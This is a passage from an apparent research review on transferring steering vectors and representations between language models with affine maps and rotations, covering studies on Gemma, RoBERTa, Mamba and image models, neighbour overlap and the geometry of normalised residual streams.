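Their steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted a map on ten million tokens of general text and used it to transfer steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. In multiple-choice tests, the transferred vectors changed the larger model's preferences much as its own vectors did, even though their formula adds the map's constant to every transferred vector, where it should cancel. In a smaller test, steering worked better when they mapped the small model's feature values, rather than its activations, to the larger model. This agrees with the superposition results, where features recovered from one network predicted the other network better than the first network's raw activations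 did.

As part of AxBench, Wu and colleagues also used an affine map to transfer concept directions between two models from the same family, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the November study, refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families once the map's training data included relevant prompts, even though transfer within a family should be easier.

Not every attempt has worked. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed (2026), who used ridge regression to transfer a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The transferred direction changed the target models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Without random directions as a control, a researcher could easily mistake a general disturbance to the model for successful transfer.

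The most closely related models are a base model and its fine-tuned version. In *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) mapped the base model's middle-layer activations to the fine-tuned model's final activations. With RoBERTa, a Transformer for text classification, the mapped activations identified the intent of banking queries with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for a linear probe on the base model and 92.0% for the fine-tuned model. In image models, sharing one map among eight datasets lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. A joint map does not always match specialised ones as closely as it did in the November study.

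### Why a rotation can fail and still work

The pure rotation in the March study did worse than a map fitted on shuffled data. But *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports that the vectors the Jacobian lens assigns to words are approximately the same across language models, up to a rotation. Each vector points in the direction that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 ordered pairs among 17 models, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words and applied it to the vectors of 300 others.

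They then steered the target towards a word, once with the carried vector and once with the target's own. Steering towards "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They compared these side effects over about 2,500 other words. At middle depth, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for ridge regression, the best linear map, so the rotation's correlation was 92% as high.

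The two results differ mainly because the researchers prepared and scored the maps differently. Murphy and Brostow subtract the mean from each model's vectors before fitting, give every mapped vector a standard length before adding it, and score by ranks, so errors in the map's constant term or in overall size don't affect their scores. Such errors fully affected the scores in the March study.

Rescaling predictions can turn a negative R² positive without changing their directions. Suppose two centred sets of activations have the same total variance, and the best rotation gives them an overall correlation of ρ. Using the rotated activations as predictions gives an R² of 2ρ − 1. Multiplying them all by ρ gives ρ² instead. With ρ = 0.4, this raises R² from −0.2 to 0.16.

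The Jacobian does not account for the difference. Murphy and Brostow also fitted rotations to ordinary activations, averaged for each word, and got a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for ridge regression. Most of ridge regression's advantage comes from rescaling axes. When they evened out each model's variance before rotating and restored the target's variance afterwards, the correlation for the Jacobian-based vectors rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to that of the best linear map.

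They also explain why angles in the residual stream might be meaningful at all, given that the output layer alone permits any invertible recoding. Many Transformers rescale each activation to a fixed length before a layer reads it:

n(h) = √d h/‖h‖.

Suppose we recode all activations with an invertible matrix M and want the next layer's matrices to undo the change. They can do so only if some matrix T satisfies n(Mh) = Tn(h) for every h. Rearranging gives

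M⁻¹Th = (‖h‖/‖Mh‖)h.

The matrix M⁻¹T therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself, which a matrix can do only if the multiple is the same for all vectors. The ratio ‖Mh‖/‖h‖ is then constant, so M must be a rotation or reflection with uniform scaling. A stretch along one axis would change what the model computes.

This argument determines the angles within one model but doesn't explain why two models would have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts. The agreement is much weaker for less similar models. Vectors carried between language models and image classifiers trained without text had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and ridge regression did little better. This is consistent with Gideoni and colleagues' conclusion that no linear map properly aligns vision and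 text models.

### Recovering a match and sharing distances

A rotation preserves distances, so it can align two spaces well only if they already have similar shapes, whereas a good affine fit shows only that a linear transformation can align them. In *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) call the first property native geometry and the second linear recoverability, and demonstrate the difference with image models. They took each model's activations for the same astronomical objects in two sky surveys and counted how many of each object's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both surveys.

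Fitting a map raised the average overlap in neighbours from 2.2% to 4.2%, compared with about 0.3% by chance. Neighbours were defined by cosine similarity, which rotation and uniform scaling leave unchanged, so the whole gain must come from uneven stretching or from the map's constant term. The fitted maps were far from rotations. A typical direction's stretch differed from the average by a factor of about 6 in the most even map and 23 in the least even one.

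Recoverability also grew faster with model size than native overlap did, so larger models can become easier to translate into one another without their distances becoming similar to the same degree. Because the overlap stayed low even after fitting, Hoy and colleagues suggest that local affine maps might reveal more, but they did not fit any.

Language models share much more of their native geometry. In the November study, Armstrong and colleagues compared 17 of them without fitting a map and found that 37% of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours were the same at middle depth. Pairs of models with more similar patterns of distances also tended to have better linear maps (rank correlation 0.62), though neither property guarantees the other.

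Two models' latent spaces can also differ overall but be similar in small regions. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Transformers with Mamba models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text. One direction dominates the variance of the Transformers' activations, while Mamba's activations spread much more evenly across directions. Even so, the nearest neighbours of individual tokens overlapped strongly between the two kinds of model at similar depths.

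Uneven stretching can change neighbour overlap, although Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe it as unaffected by linear transformations. The match is therefore stronger evidence of shared local distances than their description implies, but it does not establish that a single affine map relates the two architectures. The difference in overall spread does not rule out such a map, since stretching a single direction might account for much of it.
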